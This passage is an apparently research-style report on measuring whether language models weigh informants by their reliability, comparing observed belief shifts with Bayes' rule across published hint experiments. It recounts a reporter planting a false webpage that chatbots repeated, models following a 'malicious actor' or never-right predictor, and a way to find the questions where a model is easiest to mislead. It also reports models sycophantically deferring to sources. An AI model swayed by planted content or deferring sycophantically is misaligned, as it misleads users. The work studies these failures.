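# Measuring whether a language model trusts unreliable informants to the right degree

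## What calibrated trust in an informant means and why accuracy can miss it

A large language model gets much of what it tells users from informants, such as the user, web pages fetched by a search tool, databases and other models. Some informants are nearly always right, some are right no more often than a coin toss, and a few lie. A model has calibrated trust when it gives each informant the weight that its reliability warrants. To measure this, researchers show the model a claim from an informant, record how far the model's answer shifts, and compare that with how far it should have shifted given the informant's reliability.

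In this report, a model trusts an informant to the extent that the informant's claim raises the probability the model assigns to that claim. The measurements do not depend on whether anything in the model resembles a person's feeling of trust.

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his own little-visited website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking as fact, he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

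Those systems plainly trusted the page too much, but it is harder to say how much trust would have been right. According to Germain, in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, one chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, was not fooled. That may reflect good judgement, but a chatbot that doubted every personal website would have passed the same test, and it would also doubt the many people whose websites describe their own work correctly. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried the same trick with an article that named her the winner of a later contest, but the AI answer still named Germain as champion. Germain guesses that his story had spread to more pages by then, including his BBC article, which repeated the story while calling it false. A test that checked only whether the system rejected Notopoulos's false claim would have counted this as a success, even though the system repeated Germain's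 false claim instead.

To do better, an experimenter needs informants whose reliability is known, and a rule for how far each one ought to move a listener.

### What a claim is worth

The rule comes from Bayes' theorem. A listener's prior is the probability they give to a statement before hearing a claim, and their posterior is the probability they give to it afterwards. Odds are the probability that the statement is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to get the posterior odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the statement is true divided by its probability if the statement is false.

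Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), with the natural logarithm throughout. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have log-odds of −2.20, 0 and 2.20. As Arbital's *Bayes' rule* points out, the main advantage of this scale is that it makes the strength of evidence easier to grasp. The same evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the listener believed before, whereas the change in probability depends on that earlier belief.

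Now suppose that the question has a yes or no answer, and that an informant answers "yes". Let r be the informant's reliability, the probability that a claim from this source is correct. If the true answer is yes, the informant answers "yes" with probability r. If the true answer is no, the informant answers "yes" only by being wrong, which has probability 1 − r. The likelihood ratio is therefore r / (1 − r), and

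posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log(r / (1 − r)).

The last term is the prescribed shift. Suppose a listener gives a statement a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, and an informant who is right 90% of the time asserts it. The odds should rise ninefold to 9 to 4, and the probability to 0.69, which makes the statement more likely than not but far from certain.

The formula assumes that the informant is equally reliable whichever answer is true. A desert forecaster who predicts a dry day every morning may be right 99% of the time, but the forecasts provide no evidence about the weather, because they would be the same on the morning of a storm. The formula also assumes that the informant's errors are independent of what the listener already knows. Two newspapers that reprint the same agency report supply only one piece of evidence, so adding the prescribed shift twice would overcount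 it.

The direction of the shift depends on whether r is above or below one half. Above one half, the shift is positive and the listener should move towards the claim, by 0.41 for a source that is right 60% of the time, 2.20 at 90%, and 4.60 at 99%. At exactly one half, the shift is zero, because the informant would have been just as likely to make the claim had it been false. Below one half, the shift is negative. An informant who is right only 10% of the time carries as much information as one who is right 90% of the time, provided that the listener reverses the claim.

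The same pattern appears in less direct settings. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, had models judge whether a coloured chip came from an urn of mostly red chips or one of mostly blue. A simulated reporter drew the chip and announced its colour, truthfully with probability q. At q = 1 the report is as informative as seeing the chip, and at q = 1/2 it is uninformative. At q = 0 it is as informative as at q = 1, but a report of red means the chip was blue, and vice versa. The report should shift the model's judgement by at most log(q / (1 − q)), the prescribed shift for a plain yes/no claim, and usually by less, because even a truthful report of the chip's colour doesn't establish which urn it came from. With urns that are 70% one colour and a reporter who is truthful 80% of the time, their formula gives a shift of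 0.49, compared with a maximum of 1.39.

Dishonesty can push a source's reliability below one half, whereas bad luck and ignorance normally do not, since ignorance pulls reliability towards chance. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) separate an informant's competence from the informant's honesty, and argue that honesty is the larger problem because other people's interests seldom coincide exactly with ours. Suppose that an informant knows the answer with probability k, believes the wrong answer otherwise, and independently decides to lie with probability m. The informant's reliability is then r = k(1 − m) + (1 − k)m. An expert with k = 0.9 who never lies has a reliability of 0.9. If the expert always lies, reliability is 0.1, and the listener should believe the opposite of each claim. If the expert lies half the time, at random, reliability is exactly 0.5, and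 the listener learns nothing from the claims.

Sperber and his coauthors use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the set of mental mechanisms that, they claim, guard people against being misinformed. They distinguish vigilance from suspicion, since it is the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians can be at ease among strangers because they watch one another's paths, mostly without noticing. A listener who disbelieves everyone is not especially vigilant in this sense, because they avoid being misinformed by rejecting everything they hear instead of monitoring it.

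Some evidence suggests that people calibrate their trust in informants rather well. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* describes a Bayesian model of a listener who reasons about a speaker's goodwill and rewards. In its first experiment, 626 participants judged recommendations, such as a tip to get a certain credit card, from a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner who stood to earn a bonus of between $0 and $1,000. Participants discounted the advice more as the bonus grew, and less when they thought the adviser benevolent. Their average judgements correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99 across three scenarios. However, the researchers had fitted three of the model's parameters to the participants' own answers, and the correlation would be just as high if everyone's judgements moved only half as far as the model's predictions.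 The finding is therefore stronger evidence that people respond to the right things than that they respond by the right amount.

### The residual

To measure how much a claim moves the model, an evaluator asks the question without the claim and records the model's log-odds, then adds the claim to the prompt and records them again. The change in log-odds is the observed shift. The residual is the observed shift minus the prescribed shift, with shifts toward the claim counted as positive.

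Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.4, then raises it to 0.8 when a source that is right 70% of the time asserts it. The odds have risen from 2:3 to 4:1, a factor of six, so the observed shift is log 6, or 1.79. The prescribed shift is log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85, which leaves a residual of +0.94. The model has updated as though the source were right about 86% of the time.

A listener is credulous when it gives claims more weight than the source's reliability warrants, and skeptical when it gives them less. A calibrated listener has a residual of zero for every source. By this definition, a listener who ignores a consistent liar trusts it too much, because the prescribed shift is negative and the listener's shift is zero, which leaves a positive residual. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) compared observed log-odds shifts with the Bayesian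 ones on multiple-choice questions. They found that some models moved towards a source's answer even when the source's accuracy was given as zero in the prompt.

One could measure trust by dividing the listener's actual shift by the prescribed shift, rather than subtracting to get a residual. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), which studies the reverse case of a person taking advice from an AI, expresses trust as a multiplier on the AI's log-odds. A multiplier below 1 means the person treats the AI's reports as too extreme and shrinks them, and one above 1 means the person amplifies them. This works well when the adviser reports a probability. If the person takes that probability to be calibrated, it already reflects the adviser's ability, so a higher opinion of the adviser's general ability should make no further difference. A bare "yes" includes no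 probability, so the listener has to judge reliability from something else. The multiplier also fails when the informant is at chance. The prescribed shift is then zero, as is any multiple of it, so no multiplier can describe a listener credulous enough to shift a long way on that informant's word. The residual can record this shift, although it can also fail when a prompt moves an answer for reasons other than trust.

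### Two informants and three listeners

Researchers more often report accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly, but accuracy can be a very misleading measure of whether the model trusts an informant to the right degree.

Suppose informant A is right 90% of the time and informant B 50% of the time. Three listeners consult them equally often on yes/no questions, starting each question with both answers equally probable. After hearing the informant, each listener gives the answer it thinks more probable, or tosses a coin if it still thinks they are equally probable. A credulous listener assigns a probability of 0.9 to whatever either informant says. A skeptical listener stays at 0.5 for both informants. A calibrated listener assigns 0.9 to what A says and stays at 0.5 for B.

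| Listener | Belief in A's claim | Belief in B's claim | Accuracy | Mean Brier score | Residual on A | Residual on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0 | +2.20 |
| Skeptical | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −2.20 | 0 |
| Calibrated | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

The credulous listener repeats whatever it hears, so it is right 90% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B, or 70% overall. The calibrated listener also repeats what A says, but after B it tosses a coin, which is right half the time. The two listeners therefore have the same accuracy, even though the credulous one holds a belief of 0.9 in what B says with no evidence for it.

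Accuracy depends only on whether a belief is above or below 0.5. After a claim from A, any belief between 0.51 and 1 produces the same answer and the same 90% accuracy, while after a claim from B, any belief at all produces 50%. As long as the prior is even and no source is worse than chance, a listener who believes every claim gets the highest accuracy possible from those sources.

Accuracy does fall when misplaced trust moves a belief across 0.5. Suppose B asserts a statement that the earlier listener has good grounds for giving a probability of only 0.2. A calibrated listener stays at 0.2, answers "no", and is right 80% of the time. A credulous one rises to 0.69, answers "yes", and is right 20% of the time. Believing lying informants also lowers accuracy, because it produces wrong answers. If honest and lying informants are equally common, and the honest ones are right as often as the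 lying ones are wrong, believing everyone gives an accuracy of exactly one half, and so does reversing every statement. Whether a benchmark's accuracy figure reveals misplaced trust therefore depends on its mix of priors and sources, and a reader cannot tell from the figure alone.

The hidden error can cause harm. Someone who acts only on a probability of 80% or more would act on B's word after asking the credulous listener, and would be wrong half the time.

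A partial remedy is to score the probability itself. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a listener gives a statement and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), averaged over statements, so lower is better. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses a version of the score to evaluate text generation, and cites as an advantage that it includes a term for the spread of the whole predictive distribution, whereas the likelihood depends only on the probability of what occurred. In the example, the calibrated listener gets the best score, 0.17, but the credulous and skeptical listeners both get 0.25, even though they have made opposite mistakes.

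A little algebra shows why. If a listener believes a claim at b and the source is right with probability r, the expected Brier score is r(1 − b)² + (1 − r)b², which simplifies to

r(1 − r) + (b − r)².

The first term is uncertainty that no listener can remove, which is 0.09 for A and 0.25 for B, or 0.17 on average. The second is the penalty for misplaced trust. Because it is squared, it doesn't show whether the listener trusted too much or too little. Believing B at 0.9 instead of 0.5 adds 0.16, as does believing A at 0.5 instead of 0.9.

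Reporting accuracy and the Brier score together separates these three listeners, but only because their errors are large. Listeners with smaller errors can get the same scores while erring in opposite directions. Suppose a mildly credulous listener treats A correctly but believes B at 0.7, and a mildly skeptical one treats B correctly but believes A at 0.7. Both have an accuracy of 0.70 and a mean Brier score of 0.19, but the first has a residual of +0.85 on B and the second has a residual of −1.35 on A.

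The residuals should be kept separate for each source, because errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged. Consider a listener that moves by 1.10 for everybody, which puts its belief at 0.75 after every claim. It is too skeptical of A by 1.10 and too credulous of B by 1.10, so its average residual is zero even though it treats an expert the same as a source no better than a coin flip.

### Tests with only bad informants

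A separation test is a design or statistic that must give different results for credulous, skeptical and calibrated listeners. In the example, the calibrated listener behaves the same as the skeptical one when B is the only informant, and the same as the credulous one when A is. A test therefore needs informants of both kinds to tell all three listeners apart.

Many published tests include only one kind of claim. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked popular chatbots 30 questions. Each question rested on a false story that China, Iran or Russia had pushed, such as the claim that Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. This is useful evidence about credulity, but a chatbot that rejected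 the premise of every political question would have scored 100%. The test can't detect excess doubt because it includes no true but surprising stories.

Trust is harder to assess when a usually reliable source is wrong. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports an audit that gave models hints towards wrong answers, from a source the prompt described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. As the stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%, the rate at which Google's Gemma followed the hint rose from 1.3% to 58.6%, while a GPT model's rate rose only from 7.4% to 9.6%. This difference doesn't show that the GPT model has better judgement, because a model has good reason to be influenced by a source that is right 90% of the time, and has no way to detect that the experimenters chose only cases where the source was wrong. The paper describes the result as sensitivity to stated reliability,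 and notes that it establishes neither excessive deference nor optimal trust. Going further would require measuring how confident each model was before it saw the hint and how it responds when the same source is right.

The one-sided test is most dangerous when someone uses it to judge a remedy. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source backed its estimate with a sound description of its method and statistics that were either valid or impossible, such as a margin of error far too narrow for a sample of 2,400. They measured that source's influence on a scale from 0, where the model's estimate matched the other sources, to 1, where it matched that source. For Claude Opus 4.5, influence was 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. Yet when the model reviewed the impossible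 margin of error on its own, it identified the flaw every time.

Pradhan and Goley then added a checklist to the prompt that named the exact statistical errors to look for. The influence of the impossible statistics on Opus fell by 0.39, but the influence of the valid statistics also fell, by 0.18. Testing only the impossible statistics would have missed the second drop and made the checklist look more effective than it was. Pradhan and Goley describe the general result as blanket skepticism in place of selective discernment. That is slightly harsh for Opus, since the checklist opened a gap of about 0.2 between the two kinds of statistics where there had been almost none. Still, the improvement is small for a prompt that names the errors in advance, and for some of the other models the checklist increased the influence of the impossible statistics.

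### Trust in a source and confidence in an answer

Researchers also call a model "calibrated" when its confidence in its own answers matches how often those answers are right, whether or not an informant is involved. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

A listener's confidence can match its accuracy even when it trusts the informant far too little. Suppose the three listeners from the example state their confidence in each answer they give. The credulous one is 90% confident and right 70% of the time, a gap of 0.20. The calibrated one has no gap. The skeptical one has no gap either, because it is 50% confident in its coin tosses and right on 50% of them. The score doesn't show that it ignored everything A told it.

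Research on self-reported confidence is relevant to the residual in one way, because both depend on reading a probability out of a model, and the result varies with the method. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared several methods on the same 99 trivia questions per model. When a DeepSeek model stated its confidence along with its answer, its Brier score was 0.042. A separate estimate of the probability that the answer was true, taken after the model answered, had a Brier score of 0.132. That estimate averaged 0.776, although 90.9% of the answers were right. The gap between 0.776 and 0.909 is about 1.06 in log-odds, which is more than the entire prescribed shift for a source that is right 70% of the time. A researcher who used one method to measure belief before the claim and the other to measure it afterward could therefore find a large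 residual in a model that trusted the source to exactly the right degree.

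## Sources with a stated reliability: comparing belief shifts with Bayes' rule

The simplest way to give a model an informant of known reliability is to state the reliability in the prompt, for example by saying that a predictor is right 75% of the time and chose option D. The experimenter can then compare how far the model's belief moved with how far it should have moved under Bayes' rule. Guo and colleagues ran this test on two small models. They also ran a larger experiment in which the prompt attributed the hint to a professor, a friend or a dog without stating a reliability. The larger experiment shows how a hint's effect compares across questions, which anyone computing a residual needs to know.

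### How a hint moves an answer

The questions came from MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. For each question, Guo and colleagues chose a target, the option named in the hint, without regard to whether it was correct. They selected targets so that a model's probability of picking them without a hint ranged fairly evenly from 0 to 1. Three small open models, Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3-3B, each received 800 question-target pairs. The hint added to each question was "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?" Other versions replaced the professor with "my friend" or "my dog".

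These models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a single run doesn't reveal the probability of the final answer. The researchers therefore ran every prompt many times, 500 for Qwen and Gemma and 200 for SmolLM3, and counted how often the model chose the target. If a model chooses the target in 150 of 500 runs without the hint and 350 of 500 with it, the target's estimated probability rises from 0.3 to 0.7, an observed shift of 1.69.

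Counting has a drawback when a model always or never picks the target, because the log-odds are then infinite. The usual repair is to add half a run to each side. If the model picks the target in k of n runs, the corrected log-odds are

log((k + ½) / (n − k + ½)).

With the correction, a target that wins all 500 runs gets log-odds of 6.91 instead of infinity. The correction barely changes values in the middle of the range, but it means the experiment can't record log-odds above 6.91.

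Averaged over questions, the dog's hint moved Qwen by 2.40 in natural log-odds and Gemma by 2.08, and the professor's hint moved them by 3.86 and 3.42. The friend's hint had nearly the same effect as the dog's. The average shift hardly depended on the model's unhinted probability, as long as that was between 0.1 and 0.9. A shift of 2.40 raises a target's probability from 10% to 55%, from 50% to 92%, or from 90% to 99%. In percentage points, the same hint would have looked much stronger on the first question than on the last.

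Bayes' rule requires this constancy in log-odds. The hints also left the relative probabilities of the other three options nearly unchanged, as they should if the source's errors are random. The models therefore updated in a roughly Bayesian way, though not necessarily by the right amount.

Other experiments have found larger departures from Bayes' rule. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave models arithmetic problems along with an answer from a user or a tool, and estimated how much weight each model still gave to its own earlier leaning. A Bayesian listener gives that leaning a weight of one. Nine models gave it between 0.20 and 0.65, compared with 0.92 to 1.09 for the MMLU hints. With a weight of 0.4 and two possible answers, a claim shifts the log-odds of a model that started at 10% by 2.64 more than those of a model that started at 90%, whereas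 Bayes' rule would shift both equally.

The two teams used different tasks and mostly different models. Kawada and Kellis measured the answer line itself, while Guo and colleagues counted answers after free reasoning. Nobody has yet shown which of these differences matters. Until someone does, it is safest to report an average residual with a breakdown by the model's starting probability, because the same source could get a different average on questions the model finds easy.

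The size of the shift also varied a great deal between questions. Guo and colleagues split it into two parts:

shift = source strength + susceptibility.

Source strength depends only on who gave the hint, while susceptibility depends on the particular question and target, and averages to zero. If the dog and the friend both move a model one unit further than usual on a question, the professor should too. To check this, the researchers withheld one source's results on each question and predicted them from the other two. Adding susceptibility to the prediction cut the error by about three-quarters for Qwen and Gemma, and by nearly two-thirds for SmolLM3.

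A residual from one question reflects the question as much as the source. Bayes' rule allows some variation between questions, since a professor may know more about physics than about law. But differences in expertise can't explain why a dog easily sways the model on the same questions as a professor does.

### The prescribed shift with four options

For a yes/no claim the prescribed shift is log(r / (1 − r)). With four options it is larger. Suppose a predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If the target is the right answer, the predictor names it with probability r. If some other option is right, the predictor names the target only by being wrong and then happening to land on the target instead of the other two wrong options, which has probability (1 − r) / 3. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio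 of 3r / (1 − r), so

prescribed shift = log(3r / (1 − r)).

This comes to +3.30 at r = 0.9, +1.10 at r = 0.5, 0 at r = 0.25, and −1.85 at r = 0.05. A source that is right half the time gives no information on a yes/no question, but with four options it is right twice as often as a random guesser and deserves some weight. Belief in a claim should now rise if the source's reliability is above 25% and fall if it is below. By the same formula, the shift of 2.40 that the dog's hint produced in Qwen would be correct for a source that is right 79% of the time.

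The number 3 in the formula depends on how the source errs. Kawada and Kellis give the general version, which replaces the one-in-three chance with the probability that a mistaken source names that particular option. Suppose a source is right half the time and otherwise always names the same tempting wrong option. When it names that option, the prescribed shift is zero instead of 1.10. The prompt must therefore describe the source's errors as well as its accuracy to fix the benchmark. Guo and colleagues' prompt did this by describing an independent predictor that was correct with a given probability and otherwise chose uniformly among the three incorrect options.

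### Residuals at nine stated accuracies

The experiment tested Qwen and Gemma on 200 pairs each, with stated accuracies from 0% to 100%. Only the stated accuracy changed between conditions. The hints stayed the same and were right for 40.5% of Gemma's pairs and 44% of Qwen's. Scoring the models' answers against the key would therefore not have shown whether they trusted the source as much as its stated accuracy warranted, because the hints were right about two times in five whatever the prompt claimed.

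The table sets the average observed shifts beside the prescribed ones. The residuals are the differences, rounded after subtracting.

| Stated accuracy | Prescribed shift | Gemma: observed | Gemma: residual | Qwen: observed | Qwen: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +1.72 | +∞ | +2.00 | +∞ |
| 1% | −3.50 | +1.68 | +5.18 | +2.83 | +6.32 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +3.36 | +2.53 | +4.37 |
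| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +1.59 | +2.70 | +2.70 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +0.51 | +2.89 | +1.79 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | −0.52 | +3.30 | +1.10 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | −2.13 | +3.99 | −0.05 |
| 99% | +5.69 | +1.95 | −3.75 | +4.31 | −1.39 |
| 100% | +∞ | +2.10 | −∞ | +4.41 | −∞ |

Neither model moved away from the target on average, even when the prompt described a predictor that was never right. At 25%, where the prediction carries no information, Gemma moved toward the target by 1.59 and Qwen by 2.70. Both models also moved further for a 1% predictor than for a 5% one, so their shifts did not always increase with the stated reliability.

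Each observed shift corresponds to a reliability that would have justified it under Bayes' rule. These reliabilities ranged from 60% to 73% for Gemma and from 71% to 96% for Qwen. Both models trusted bad predictors too much and good ones too little, but Qwen remained too trusting up to a stated accuracy of 75% and was clearly too skeptical only at 99% and 100%. At 95% its residual was almost zero, so an experimenter who tested only that source would have concluded that Qwen was calibrated.

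Gemma's belief shifted by 2.10 for a predictor with a stated accuracy of 100%, 2.08 for a dog, and 3.42 for a professor. The predictor's figure comes from 200 of the 800 pairs and from a different wording, so small differences mean little. But a professor's opinion should not outweigh a prediction that the prompt describes as certain to be right. Gemma seems to have responded much more to the kind of source than to its stated accuracy.

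### Liars, warnings and denials

A prompt can also signal unreliability in words. When Guo and colleagues attributed the hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average shift fell to 0.44 in both models. This is far smaller than the shift for the dog, but still in the wrong direction, because a competent liar's recommendation is evidence against the recommended option.

The average combines two different responses. In some runs, the model's written reasoning was that the suggestion should be rejected because of its source. In others, the model treated the hint as an order. In one transcript, Gemma wrote that it had to select the letter that the malicious actor believed to be correct. A shift of this kind should not be counted as trust in the liar, because the model was obeying an instruction it had misread.

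The malicious hint did the most damage on the questions where ordinary hints moved Qwen most. From the pairs with a wrong target, the researchers selected those where the friend's hint had worked best. On these, the malicious hint lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.7 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for a random selection. Someone who wanted to mislead the model could therefore use harmless hints to find the questions where it is easiest to mislead.

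Warnings reduced the models' belief shifts, but not enough. The researchers put the hints inside a mock passage from a question-and-answer website, then added a sentence calling the excerpt untrusted and telling the model not to rely on its suggested answer. For the professor's hint, the warning reduced Gemma's average shift from 3.60 to 2.06 and Qwen's from 3.67 to 1.71. For the dog's hint, Gemma's fell from 3.18 to 1.63 and Qwen's from 2.01 to 0.99. Bayes' rule doesn't prescribe an exact shift here because "untrusted" doesn't specify a numerical reliability. But a model that followed the instruction would not have shifted at all, so the remaining shift is a fair estimate of the residual.

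In a further experiment, the hint said that the professor thought the answer was *not* the target, and Qwen moved by −3.1 and Gemma by −1.5. Both models can therefore move away from an option when the hint rejects it outright, but they fail to do so when they would have to work out the rejection from the source's record. A tendency to pick any option that is mentioned cannot fully explain this failure, because the hint in this experiment also mentioned the target.

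When a predictor that is never right names D, it gives the same information as a statement that the answer is not D. Yet Qwen's belief shifted by +2.00 for the never-right predictor and by −3.1 for the professor's denial. The two figures come from different sets of questions, but that doesn't explain a gap as large as five units.

Guo and colleagues suggest that training may explain why a useless source sways language models. They built a very small model for an artificial task with two sources of hints, one informative and one worthless, and rewarded it equally for following either. The trained model moved substantially towards the worthless source's hints, though it moved further towards the informative source's. A language model rewarded for going along with users could acquire the same habit. The researchers had no access to the training history of Qwen or Gemma, so they offer this only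 as a possible cause.

They also note that they used small models, with roughly two to four billion parameters, because hundreds of runs per prompt would cost too much on large ones.

### Larger models and the difference between sensitivity and calibration

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* audited larger models using hints that stated a source's accuracy and always pointed to a wrong answer. It covered 5,000 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 each in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. For each question, the researchers picked one wrong option and varied the sentence recommending it. They reported how often each model switched to that option on questions it had answered correctly without a hint.

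| Model | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 50% of the time | Source right 90% of the time | "A subject expert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

Gemma-4-31B responded strongly to the stated accuracy, and Claude responded once it reached 90%. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B hardly responded, though Qwen3-32B switched far more often than GPT-5.4. All four models switched more often for an unnamed expert than for a source described as 90% accurate. They may have treated experts as more than 90% accurate, or the word "expert" may have had more effect than a number.

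The researchers call this sensitivity rather than calibration, mainly because they measured switches instead of probabilities. The model switches only if the hint makes the wrong answer more probable than the right one, so a switch also depends on how far ahead the right answer was before the hint.

On a four-option question, a recommendation from a source that is right 90% of the time should multiply the odds of the recommended option against any other by 27. A calibrated listener should therefore switch to the recommended option whenever it favoured the right answer over that option by less than 27 to 1. For a 50% source, the threshold is 3 to 1. For a 20% source, the recommendation counts slightly against the option, so the listener should never switch.

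GPT-5.4's rate of 9.6% would therefore be correct if the model had favoured the right answer by more than 27 to 1 on about nine-tenths of these questions, and much too low if its odds had been close to even on many of them. Without hints, it answered only 46% of all the questions correctly, which suggests that its odds were close to even on some. But the audit collected only one response to each prompt, which isn't enough to estimate the model's odds.

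The thresholds also depend on the number of options, which can vary between questions in the audit. With ten options, a source that is right 20% of the time is twice as good as chance, so its recommendation should move a listener towards the claim, with a shift of +0.81. With four options, the same source is worse than chance, and the shift should be −0.29, away from the claim.

The audit also does not show how many switches the hint caused. Any small change to a prompt can make a model switch answers, sometimes to the recommended option by chance. The researchers tested an irrelevant filler sentence but did not report how often models switched to that option after it. Without this baseline, Claude's 2.6% and 2.1% could be entirely noise. The baseline matters less for Gemma's rise, which is far too large to be due to chance.

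*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) likewise found that models followed a source's answer more often when the prompt gave the source a better record. This shows that the response rises with reliability, but not that it rises enough. The small Qwen model's shifts also rose as the stated accuracy went from 5% to 95%, but only by 1.46 (from 2.53 to 3.99), whereas under Bayes' rule they should have risen by 5.89.

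### Whether a printed figure is a fair benchmark

All these comparisons assume that the model should believe the figure in the prompt. But the figure is someone's claim, and the model cannot check it. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the formal point that a reported probability has a Bayesian benchmark only when combined with a model of its source. The formula log(3r / (1 − r)) uses a very simple model of the source, which assumes that the prompt describes the source perfectly.

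A model has good reason to doubt a printed accuracy figure. Kawada and Kellis argue that anyone who can write text that a model reads can also write credentials into it, so its origin can't be proved from the text alone. A model that moved by 5.69 for every web page claiming 99% accuracy would be easy to manipulate.

This objection justifies the negative residuals at high stated accuracies much better than the positive residuals at low ones. Someone who wants to push a model towards an answer has a reason to overstate the source's accuracy, but normally has none to understate it. A model that is wary of manipulation should therefore accept "right 5% of the time" more readily than "right 95% of the time".

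The amount of doubt required is also implausible. Gemma's shift of 1.72 at a stated accuracy of 0% would be right for a source that is correct 65% of the time. To justify that shift, the stated accuracy could have at most a 35% chance of being true, even if the predictor were always correct whenever the stated accuracy was false. It would also be odd to doubt the stated accuracy but accept the prediction without question, since the same prompt supplies both. Between stated accuracies of 0% and 100%, the reliability implied by Gemma's shifts rises by only 8 percentage points, as expected if the stated accuracy had about 8% of the weight and a fixed assumption had the rest. For Qwen, the stated accuracy has about 25% of the weight.

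A related objection is that people rarely mention a hint unless they think it matters, so a model trained on human writing might take the mere presence of a prediction as a sign that it is worth following. The negative shifts after a professor's denial don't refute this, because people naturally pass on denials, and a denial plainly points away from the option. It is hard to see why anyone would pass on the prediction of a machine that is never right. A prompt that explained why it included a useless prediction would be a better test, since it would account for the prediction's presence without changing the shift that Bayes' rule prescribes.

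Another approach is to test how a model responds when later evidence contradicts the source. Li and colleagues gave models a report on a coin's chance of landing heads, from a source whose earlier reports had been accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. They then showed the models new tosses. A Bayesian listener should first discount the report according to the source's record, then abandon it if the tosses contradict it.

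Suppose the 95% source reports a 75% chance of heads, and the coin then lands heads only 4 times in 16. If a mistaken report carries no information, the probability that this report was right falls from 0.95 to about 0.01. A listener who privately doubts the 95% figure should reach nearly the same conclusion, so the second half of the test depends much less on whether the model believes the stated reliability.

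Of the six models given this test, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the report and dropped it when the tosses contradicted it. Yet in the audit, the same model followed 20% and 90% sources equally often. The tasks were very different, and the contrasting results suggest that one format is not enough to judge whether a model is sensitive to reliability.

Arnold and colleagues did not tell the model how often their reporter was truthful. With this design, the experimenter has to infer what reliability the model assumed.

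### Where the residual misleads

Even when everyone accepts the stated accuracy, a residual can be misleading. At a stated accuracy of 0%, the prescribed shift is minus infinity, so any finite response gives an infinite residual, and an average that includes it is meaningless. Accuracies near 0% also distort the residual. Lowering the stated accuracy from 1% to 0.1% lowers the prescribed shift from −3.50 to −5.81, so if a model responds identically to both, its residual rises by 2.31. Keeping stated accuracies between about 5% and 95% avoids most of these problems.

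The ceiling on measured log-odds causes a different distortion. With 500 runs, the highest possible value is 6.91. A model that already picks the target 98% of the time starts at 3.89, so the experiment can record a shift of at most 3.02, which is less than the professor's average effect on Qwen. When Guo and colleagues simulated hints with a constant average effect, the measured shifts still shrank when the starting belief was near certainty.

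The ceiling makes a trusting model look more skeptical than it is. In the test of stated accuracies, Qwen's ceiling was 5.99, with 200 runs per prompt. For any target that Qwen already picked more than 57% of the time, even a calibrated response to the 99% predictor would have fallen short of the prescribed shift of 5.69. Some of Qwen's residual of −1.39 at that accuracy is therefore an artefact. The ceiling can't explain the results at 25%, where the correct response was not to shift.

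Liars also make the residual hard to interpret because a listener who ignores a liar counts as too trusting, as does one who believes the lie. If a listener starts at 0.5 on a yes/no question and the source is right 10% of the time, the prescribed shift in log-odds is −2.20. A listener who ignores the source has an observed shift of zero and a residual of +2.20. A listener who gives the source's answer a probability of 0.9 has an observed shift of +2.20 and a residual of +4.39.

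The first listener also has the same residual as one that treats a coin-flipping source as 90% reliable, although the first failed to treat a liar's claim as evidence against itself and the other accepted a worthless claim. A report should therefore always give the observed shift as well as the residual.

Residuals of opposite sign also cancel when averaged over sources. Suppose one source is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and a listener who starts at 50% ends at 78.6% after a yes/no claim from either. The listener's log-odds rise by 1.30 both times, so the residuals are −0.90 and +0.90, and their mean is zero.

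The same thing happens in real data. Gemma's average residual over the stated accuracies of 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% is only −0.14, although the model barely distinguished between the four accuracies.

A remedy is to plot the observed shift against the prescribed shift for each source and fit a straight line:

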